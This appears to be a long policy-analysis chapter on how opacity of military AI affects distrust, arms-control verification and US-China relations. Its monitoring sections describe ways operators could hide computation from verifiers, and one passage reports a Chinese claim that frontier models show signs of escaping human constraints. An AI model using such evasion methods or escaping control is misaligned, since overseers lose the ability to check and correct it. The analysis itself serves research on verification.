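The argument about opacity assumes that governments judge rivals by what they build. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) tested this assumption using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. It examined British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

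Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies focused more on military inventories, which they had the staff and experience to count. If this is still true, the difficulty of counting military AI should trouble intelligence agencies more than political leaders.

A leader who already distrusts a rival may also dismiss clear evidence of its restraint as a trick. Suppose an observer believes that hostile states would avoid building the recognisable weapon 80 percent of the time, in order to look peaceful. When a rival does not build it, the observer's estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile falls only from 20 to 18 percent. The observer still arms, even though the rival has nothing more to reveal about its weapons.

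The study concerns how leaders formed their views, not whether those views were correct, and it predates foundation models. It is still a reason to doubt that better information about AI would be enough to calm a leader who already expects the worst.

### When openness makes things worse

A clear view of a rival's military may confirm that it is dangerous. In the numerical example, seeing a recognisable weapon raises the estimate of hostility to 69 percent, although 8 of the 26 rivals that cause this alarm are peaceful. Before the First World War, Britain could see that Germany was building a powerful navy, and it feared the ships because it knew they were military.

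An observer can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted to be allowed 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which insisted on 60 percent. Everyone knew these figures, and they deepened Japanese suspicion. A Japanese spokesman said that the American position looked like an attempt to keep open the possibility of attack.

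Secrecy can protect a weak state, too. Suppose an attacker will act only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. It would have an 80 percent chance against a country whose AI-assisted defences work badly and a 20 percent chance against one whose defences work well. If both kinds of country are equally common and it cannot tell them apart, its chance is 50 percent and it attacks neither. If it could inspect their defences, it would attack the country whose defences work badly.

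A government may therefore have good defensive reasons to hide its military AI, so secrecy is poor evidence of hostility. Greater transparency could prevent some wars that start from needless fear, but it could also cause others by showing rivals that a state is weak. Which effect is larger depends on whether rivals mostly fear each other or are mostly looking for an opportunity to attack.

### Politics as the source of both secrecy and distrust

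States that are already in conflict have reason both to distrust each other and to hide what they do, so secrecy and distrust would appear together even if neither caused the other. If the observer in the numerical example starts with only a 1 percent suspicion of its rival, the opaque technology raises it to 1.1 percent, and nobody arms. This may be why allies can tolerate a good deal of secrecy in each other's armed forces.

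Politicians can also increase the alarm deliberately. *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity* (2021) argues that public figures use particular accounts of danger to win support for measures against opponents that have dual-use technology. When the opponents respond, their response seems to justify the warning. Dual-use technology suits such campaigns because nobody can easily prove that it is harmless.

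Opacity might still make a political conflict worse. To measure its effect, researchers could compare how the same two rivals react to technologies that are easy to recognise as military and to ones that are not. If suspicion is equally strong in every case, the conflict explains it. If suspicion is stronger for opaque technologies and eases when one side provides better evidence, opacity probably contributes. Vaynman and Volpe also treat technology as one of several influences on whether states cooperate.

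### Fear of a decisive lead

Some fears about AI are more about what a rival might become able to do than what it is doing now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which only the United States has AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Some strategists think this could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every important contest indefinitely.

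Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible. To gain it, the leading state would have to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. But a rival might attack early just because it believes the advantage is coming and its own survival is at stake.

A leading state could try to prevent this by showing that it would not use its power to destroy others. This would be difficult because the state could gain enormously from breaking its promise once it has the advantage, and its leaders or their aims could change by then.

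Patell and Guest use a simple model to compare kinds of promise. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by dominating its rival, and m the loss attached to its promise. If it loses m only when it breaks the promise, domination is worth V − m and restraint is worth zero, so it keeps the promise when m is at least V. If it gives up m in advance and cannot recover it, domination is worth V − m and restraint is worth −m, so domination is still better by V, however large m is. A large sacrifice made in advance therefore gives little reassurance in this model, because an aggressive state would willingly make it to avoid an early attack.

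A state that breaks a promise damages its reputation, but that penalty is probably too small to deter it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But a state with very powerful AI might be able to take them back by force, or be so rich that losing them would not matter to it.

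A more ambitious approach would remove the ability to dominate. Developers could try to build models that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, though they cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would need to verify that the known models have this restriction and that no secret model lacks it. It would also have to worry about new weapons that the restricted models helped invent.

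Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that work only in certain places or only after an enemy attacks. A missile that shuts down when it crosses the border would resemble the fixed fortifications that Jervis considered among the clearest examples of defence. But the missile's owner might find a way to remove the restriction, whereas a fort cannot be made to move.

Measures meant to reassure can also cause alarm. If the United States announced stricter oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, a rival might conclude that the country was close to having them. Patell and Guest think the reassurance would probably outweigh this risk.

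They are more optimistic when the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy its rivals. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units in an early war and 100 if dominated, so that it attacks only if the risk of domination exceeds 20 percent. If it puts the three probabilities at 90, 80 and 50 percent, the combined risk is 36 percent and it attacks. If reassurance halves the last probability, the risk falls to 18 percent and the rival waits.

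If the rival thought the first two probabilities were only 50 percent each, it would wait even if it was 75 percent sure that the United States would use the advantage. Uncertainty about how powerful AI will become can therefore help keep the peace, though not knowing what its owner wants can endanger it. Secrecy about capabilities is still risky, because a rival that cannot see them may imagine something worse.

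## What past arms control shows about dual-use technology

If hidden use increases distrust, rival states should find it easier to agree to limit weapons they can recognise than technology that might be civilian. Arms control provides many tests of this, because every modern agreement limits something with at least some civilian use.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted five of them twice because those technologies changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology (integration). They then examined whether governments reached an agreement and how those governments planned to check compliance.

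### Why inspection can reveal too much

A government rarely limits its own weapons unless it can tell whether its rival is doing the same. Intelligence services can recognise a battleship under construction without entering the shipyard. When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, an agreement needs more inspection, because somebody has to go inside and look closely to tell them apart.

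When a technology is used widely across a country's economy and armed forces, allowing inspections is more dangerous for that country. Suppose inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones. They may also learn about weaknesses in other drones, how many the country could build in a war, and trade secrets that would help their own companies. At a military base, they would also see other military equipment kept near the drones. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn much less about the rest of a country's armed forces, because nuclear technology has few other military uses.

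Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the conflict between transparency and security has prevented many agreements. If an agreement reveals enough to reassure one side, it may also help that side attack, in which case the other side will back out. But an agreement that protects military secrets may leave room to cheat.

Suppose each inspection has a 20 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the monitoring government wants at least a 75 percent chance of exposing one each year. It needs seven inspections a year, so if its rival will tolerate only five, they cannot agree. They could agree if the weapon were easier to recognise, so that each inspection had a 40 percent chance of success and three were enough, or if it were less integrated, so that the rival would tolerate ten.

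The United States and the Soviet Union had a real dispute of this kind in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. At the 20 percent rate in the example, three inspections would expose a violation 49 percent of the time and seven would expose one 79 percent of the time. Neither government had calculated its number this way; each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

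### Four groups of technology

Vaynman and Volpe's two measures divide the 29 episodes into four groups.

| Military use | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Few | 2 | Rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | 2 |
| Easy to recognise | Many | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles, drones before 2006 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries |
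| Hard to recognise | Few | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, rockets before 1970 | 3 |
| Hard to recognise | Many | 5 | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953, drones after 2006, satellites after 1970 | 1, with no system for checking compliance |

Governments reached some kind of agreement in all 18 episodes in which the military version of a technology was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the other 11. Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone", because an agreement there would need close inspection that neither side could safely allow.

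Warships are an example of recognisable technology with many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and aircraft carriers without inspectors, since intelligence services could tell warships from merchant ships. When governments did need inspectors for such technology, they restricted their access. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

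Civilian nuclear programmes are hard to tell from military ones because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into their civilian plants. West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use these inspections for industrial espionage. But they also expected the inspections to show that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University.

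Defeated countries have had to accept inspections that others would probably refuse. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany, which had about 7,000 factories, tried to separate machinery for making weapons from machinery for general use. Many machines could do both, and the company Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway work. Vaynman and Volpe note that the inspectors had to keep returning without warning to check that factories had not resumed making arms.

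Vaynman and Volpe rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five. The moderate case is biotechnology after 1953, because governments banned biological weapons but created no system to verify the ban. In the neutral cases, Vaynman and Volpe could not separate the effect of the technology from other causes, such as a victor's power over a defeated enemy.

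### Rockets, satellites and drones

Technologies that moved from one group to another provide better evidence than a single snapshot, because fewer other things differ between the two periods.

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. At the time, the same rockets could carry satellites or warheads. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified intercontinental missile. The American plan therefore required inspectors to visit civilian as well as military rocket plants and to examine rockets before launch. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and the talks failed.

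By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, and space rockets had become larger and visibly different from them. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union on limits for long-range missiles.

Other things had changed too. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, spy satellites had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. In 1964 it had been behind and had little reason to accept a freeze. Vaynman and Volpe answer the point about satellites with a 1971 American intelligence estimate, in which analysts distinguished Soviet military rockets from civilian ones by their design and launch sites, not by better cameras. This does not rule out the Soviet Union's stronger position as a cause.

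According to the study's appendix, American officials privately doubted their own 1964 plan because inspections "might disclose sensitive US information" about warheads. But under the theory, such fears should have been manageable because rockets had few uses. Evidently, even a technology with low integration can contain secrets that a government will not reveal.

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart between the 1960s and the 1970s. In the 1960s, American analysts could usually work out a Soviet satellite's purpose from its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but set up no inspections to verify the ban. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more manoeuvrable, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a planned ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American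 Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to confirm this.

Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle reveal hidden weapons, but that the information disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". By then satellites served much of the armed forces and the civilian economy, so inspectors could have learned about both.

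The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement, SALT II, in June 1979, when their talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stuck on how to tell weapons from peaceful spacecraft. General hostility cannot easily explain why one negotiation succeeded while the other stalled, because the two rivals were conducting both at the same time. Although they may have wanted a missile agreement more, this comparison is the closest in the study to a direct test of whether opacity makes an existing rivalry harder to manage.

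Military drones became harder to distinguish from civilian ones after 2006, when American aviation regulators issued their first commercial drone licence. By 2019 the regulators had issued more than 1.1 million. Earlier military drones such as the Predator had no real civilian equivalent. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but by 2012 these rules covered only 7 percent of drone systems. Governments have considered new limits since 2006 but have not agreed on any. Commercial interests may explain much of this failure, since exporters wanted to sell drones even when a model was recognisably military.

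### How the INF Treaty handled similar missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Hickey uses it as a model for AI because both governments thought these missiles were destabilising and were confident they could identify them. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched crews destroy them.

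The inspectors' work was harder than this list suggests. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage. But the missiles were physical objects that inspectors could measure.

Shorter-range missiles also had more military uses than intercontinental ones, and both governments feared that inspectors would learn about other weapons. The treaty therefore limited inspections to a set period, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. It lasted until 2019.

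Hickey thinks governments might similarly let inspectors into data centres, though he says the idea needs more work. Confirming which AI model runs inside a weapon would be much harder, because its owner could change the software after the inspectors left, whereas no one could quickly turn an SS-20 missile into an SS-25.

### Weaknesses in the data

Vaynman and Volpe developed the theory, coded the technologies and judged how well the results fitted it. They published their coding rules and case studies, so others can check their decisions, but some of those decisions affect the result considerably.

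Chemical and biological technology are the clearest example. Both are hard to recognise, and the study's main table lists both as having few military uses and many civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemical technology among the hard-to-recognise technologies with few uses, where they expect inspections to work, and biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone. This matches the outcomes, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. But if they had put chemical technology in the dead zone too, the difference between the two groups would almost disappear, with agreements in two of six episodes in the dead zone and two of five in the other group.

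The data therefore support the importance of distinguishability much better than the importance of integration. The best evidence for integration comes from the documents, in which officials explained what they feared inspectors would see.

Officials can also use doubts about verification to block agreements they dislike for other reasons. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that this was true, but that how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could stress the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters could stress the difficulties.

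Domestic politics can affect both whether rivals agree to arms control and how they inspect each other. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after events such as a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then sign agreements with little monitoring, while those that expect deception take a risk on agreements with extensive monitoring. The 2023 study includes both types of agreement but explains them by technology. The two explanations are compatible, but 29 episodes are too few to measure how much each contributes.

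The absence of a treaty is also a poor measure of distrust. The Soviet Union and the United States deeply distrusted each other when they signed SALT II. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement limiting motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but few governments have worried much about a rival's vehicles. Their study shows more directly that dual-use technology makes promises hard to check. Whether this increases suspicion depends on what each government already fears.

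### Whether the pattern applies to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their prediction is an inference, because their 29 episodes leave out components, enabling technologies and methods of production. Most military AI belongs in these categories, since it usually makes other equipment or staff work better.

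In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate some of the technologies they excluded. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and no agreement limits either technology. They excluded such technologies because rivals often gain from competing over them and have little reason to limit them. Counting each missing treaty as a success for the theory would have made it look stronger than it is.

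The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research institute, objects to comparing AI with past arms control. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) accepts the comparison but judges the conditions for controlling AI less favourable than those in past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions.

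Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing on chips covered by the agreement. It would set no caps, but both countries would have to allow monitoring of the largest runs. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both governments would get warning of major advances. Daley assumes that they want this warning, which is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

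A large AI training run is easy to notice from outside, as missile silos were, but the data center running it may also serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies, which makes it resemble a biotechnology plant. How easily an agreement on AI computing can be checked therefore depends on what states promise. A promise about the size of a training run is much easier to check than a promise that the resulting model will have only civilian uses.

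The table shows what different kinds of monitoring could achieve, based on Daley's analysis and several technical proposals. The last column adds what each kind would miss about military use.

| Evidence | What it could show | What else it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | A large data centre is operating | How much computing a country could mobilise | What the computing is for |
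| Chip inventories and usage records | How many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them | Bottlenecks, breakdowns and sites that do security work | Undeclared chips, and the purpose of declared ones |
| Records of network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | How a laboratory organises its training | What happens to the model on other computers |
| Cryptographic proofs, or running the work again | Whether the declared computation took place | Little in principle, but running it again requires secret code | Later fine-tuning and use |

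The last column matters because an army could adapt a declared civilian model, as with the vehicle detector, with computing far below any threshold aimed at the largest training runs.

A fixed threshold would also become less useful over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without any new training run to declare.

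Cheating on an AI agreement may be as hard to detect as cheating was in nuclear inspections. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites but largely missed an extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991 (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). An AI inspector who checks every declared data centre could likewise miss a secret one. Early detection matters more for AI because a state can copy a finished model, unlike a bomb, so detecting a violation after training has ended may be too late.

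### Early tests of monitoring tools

Researchers have begun to test parts of such a system. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work an operator could run on AI chips while an outsider monitored the chips' electricity use. An electricity meter is attractive because it can sit outside the computer, where the operator's software cannot alter its readings.

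Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper limit on hidden computation from the energy that known and unknown computations might use, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out more hidden computation than the machine could have done in total in its declared mode. This is mainly because the energy a computation uses depends on how the chip performs it, so the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

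Extra checks, including rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, reduced the limit to less than a tenth of the machine's capacity. This is a large improvement, though a tenth of a very large data centre could still do a great deal. The calculation is also valid only if the declared work took place, which another method would have to confirm.

One such method, proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is for a data centre trusted by both sides to rerun part of a declared computation and report only whether the results match, so the rest could stay secret. But the operator would still have to share code with the data centre, and in some futures a government might guard that code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

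An inspector who repeats an AI computation to check it may get a slightly different result, because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel and small differences in their order can affect the output. An operator who cheated could blame a mismatch on this effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way for operators to record enough extra information for an inspector to reproduce the original output exactly, so that each check ends in a pass or fail. The method applies to running a model, and an agreement on training would need a similar check for training runs.

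Cryptography could let an operator prove that a computation took place without revealing its contents, but this is currently too slow for routine use with large models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), a full proof takes hundreds of seconds for each question to a model with billions of parameters. In the paper's faster method, the operator commits to a record of the computation before knowing which parts an inspector will examine. The inspector then checks a few entries chosen at random.

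This method works only if models that behave differently leave different records. It is well suited to catching an operator who secretly substitutes another model. A military version that differs only slightly from the declared model may be harder to catch, and an operator who runs only the declared model could still use it to analyse intelligence.

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint and a timestamp for all of this data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produces the same fingerprints. The device is still an untested design. Monitoring closer to the chips would show more of what they do, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the connections of individual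 chips as very difficult.

On-site inspections need the least new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. But they may also see other things while they are there, which is the same problem that blocked the anti-satellite talks.

Daley proposes that designers make monitoring "filterable". A system would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He cites an experiment that measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks. It is still unknown whether this would work against a hostile state.

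Governments may find it easier to start with less demanding measures. The Alva Myrdal Centre compared past treaties and found that those covering riskier weapons tend to have more compliance measures, but not always more intrusive ones. It thinks reporting rules would be easier to apply to AI than rules requiring deep access to models and training data. Reporting rules would give rivals some warning, but would depend heavily on honest reports.

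Agreements could also restrict what states do with AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on behaviour, whose effects others can observe, and Hickey suggests limits on the weapons that AI controls. A government could then leave its rival's civilian models alone. However, a violation of rules on behaviour becomes visible only after it has done its damage. Limits on weapons would avoid this problem, but they would do little to restrict hacking or intelligence analysis, which need no distinctive weapon.

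### AI as both detective and accomplice

AI may improve monitoring. The organisation that prepares to enforce the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes, the problem that divided the negotiators in 1963. Machine learning can also combine several kinds of measurement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts about 300 sensor stations in the international network that monitors for tests and samples the air.

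AI can also help a state hide. Allison and Herzog compare the two effects for secret nuclear weapons programmes with a simple index:

advantage of concealment = ability to conceal − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog start with 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, so the index begins at −30, with detection ahead. In their scenarios, concealment improves quickly as companies develop better AI for other purposes, then slows as the technology matures. Detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis leads governments to fund it, so concealment can overtake it between jumps. The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to think about the contest, not as a forecast.

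Better analysis also creates a problem that their index leaves out. A rival could combine harmless-looking reports about chip use with job advertisements and satellite images to work out a laboratory's schedule, or store the reports and search them again years later with a stronger model. Daley expects an inspected government to respond by sharing less, which would leave its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even when it also helps detect cheating.

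## How the United States and China read each other's AI

Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its AI, so each government judges the other's AI by what the other publishes, buys and uses in war. Officials on both sides are openly suspicious. This may be because they cannot see how the other country uses AI, but they may also dislike what they can see, or be carrying over a rivalry older than the technology.

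### What Chinese officials say they fear

China's government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", undermine mutual trust and escalate conflicts, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). As a remedy, it urged major countries to use military AI prudently and stop seeking absolute military advantage. This suggests the government was at least as worried about a rival's ambition as about being unable to see what the rival was doing.

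China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited the AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran as evidence, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Chen was reacting to something the United States had done openly, and a fuller account of how Maven chose its targets might have alarmed him more.

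Chinese officials are also suspicious of American policy on civilian AI, and argue that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. On November 16, 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao objected to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive circles, as Zeng reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Her complaint that the United States wanted to shut China out has little to do with whether anyone can tell a military model from a civilian one.

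Another Chinese fear is losing control of AI. The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). A government with this fear has a reason to talk to a rival it doesn't trust. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said that the two countries had a responsibility to develop and govern AI jointly, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

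### What American officials say about China

American complaints relate more directly to the argument about hidden use. In a 2020 fact sheet, the US State Department described China's policy of military-civil fusion as an effort to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. The department said the policy exploited universities and private companies, often without their knowledge. A laboratory that may not know it is helping the army cannot reliably assure others that its work is civilian.

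McFaul and colleagues studied contract notices and found that most of the Chinese military's repeat AI suppliers reported no state ownership, which partly supports this worry. But the notices were public, and American researchers could read who the suppliers were and what they had sold, so part of the alarm is based on known military work.

In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, the most direct official statement that opacity is itself a problem. He was explaining a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related security incidents, a much narrower subject than how their armed forces use AI from day to day.

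### Chip controls and what they reveal

Governments' actions can be better evidence of their views than their statements, especially when those actions require a sacrifice. Before October 2022, US controls on AI chips depended largely on the buyer. An American company could sell an advanced chip to a Chinese internet company but not to the Chinese military. That month, the Commerce Department began to require a licence to send chips above a certain performance to any buyer in China. It gave military reasons, including China's use of such chips to design weapons, speed up military planning and improve autonomous systems, and also cited human rights abuses.

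Restricting chip sales to a whole country makes sense if officials cannot tell which buyers would supply its army. Suppose 5 of 100 Chinese buyers would pass chips to the army. If US officials can identify those five, they can refuse them and let American companies sell to the other 95. Otherwise, they must either let the army get chips or turn away 95 civilian customers. The 2022 change to countrywide restrictions is the strongest sign that hidden military use affects American policy.

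Officials also had another reason for the rule. A few weeks before it, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States needed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A government with that aim would restrict sales even if it knew exactly what every buyer would do. Bessent said something similar in November 2026, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

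Opacity alone is also a poor explanation for how the controls later changed. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced chip that earlier rules had blocked. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese buyers' use of chips had not become easy to observe in 2025, or suddenly harder to observe a year later. The changes more likely came from trade bargaining, pressure from companies and the spying allegations at Nvidia that preceded the latest curbs. Opacity may explain why the United States has controls on the whole country but little about how strict they are in a given month.

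The uncertainty is real, however, when computing is rented. The chip never enters China, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The company that owns the data centre may know which customer is paying, but a model for finding vehicles and a model for checking crops can look much the same to the company.

China has answered with its own export controls. In December 2024, it banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users and, in principle, all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which both chip makers and weapons makers use. It suspended the second ban in November 2025. Chinese officials had the same difficulty as American officials, because gallium that goes to a civilian chip company may end up in a radar.

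Chinese officials have also suspected that American chips contain hidden features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible "backdoors", or secret means of access. Members of the US Congress had been calling for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The uncertainty here was about what the seller had put in the product rather than how the buyer would use it.

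Chinese companies have since ordered few H200s. Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own chips, which he believes are many years behind. Buyers would also order few if they feared backdoors or expected the United States to cut off supplies later.

### Suspicion of ordinary use

The American accusations of industrial-scale distillation are a sign of suspicion partly because three security agencies made them, treating copying by commercial companies as a national security matter. A request sent to collect training data can look just like one from an ordinary customer, so an American AI company has to infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests. Chinese officials defend the practice, so the two governments disagree about whether it is legitimate as well as how much of it takes place. Better monitoring would help only with the disagreement about the amount.

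Reuters found in Chinese researchers' own papers and patents that the Chinese military had used the outputs of American AI. Like the contract notices, this published evidence gave American officials a reason for distrust that went beyond speculation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments rarely argue in public about what they may want to do with a particular AI model, but the US government did after Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

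The legal outcome is mixed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

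A Chinese analyst could learn from this that the United States would not promise a supplier to avoid these uses. The refusal would not show that the Pentagon was planning them, because a government might refuse only to stop a company from setting limits on its armed forces. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Pentagon plans to use Claude in autonomous weapons. If a government with such plans would refuse restrictions 95 percent of the time, and one without them 70 percent of the time, the refusal raises that chance only to 58 percent.

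The dispute showed which uses the company and the government had failed to rule out, but not which systems run Claude, what safeguards Pentagon staff apply to it or what other companies have agreed to. Outsiders rarely learn even that much, and a Chinese company that argued with its own military would be unlikely to do so in open court.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more to a foreign government than the original dispute. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Pentagon was therefore uneasy about an American developer that was subject to American courts and already supplied its systems. Chinese and American officials have far more reason to worry about who can influence the other country's models. They would still worry even if both sides knew exactly what each model was used for, because the developer might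 change the model later.

Chen's article, published the week before the appeals ruling, shows that at least one senior Chinese official was concerned about the American military's use of AI in the strikes in Iran, where Claude had been part of Maven. The Pentagon's refusal related only to possible future uses.

### When AI companies work openly with armies

Some distrust may grow because links between AI companies and armed forces are becoming more visible. Bego describes a trend she calls "patriotic tech", in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft seek defence contracts and present themselves as supporting American goals. She expects companies and armed forces to become dependent on each other, which could deepen distrust between countries and push them to separate their technology.

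A company's public contract with the Pentagon makes its civilian products harder for Chinese officials to interpret. They know its models have military uses, and they may wonder whether everything else it sells does too, such as the chatbot on a Chinese student's phone or the cloud service that a Chinese exporter uses abroad.

Bego sees similar worries among countries that are not rivals of the United States. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and suppliers under their own control, even if it costs more or the products are less mature. They mostly fear that a foreign supplier or its government could cut them off or pressure them. This distrust involves little fear of attack and does not depend on hidden military use. Bego does not measure distrust, but she thinks it could eventually divide the market into political blocs with incompatible systems.

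### Arms race or security dilemma

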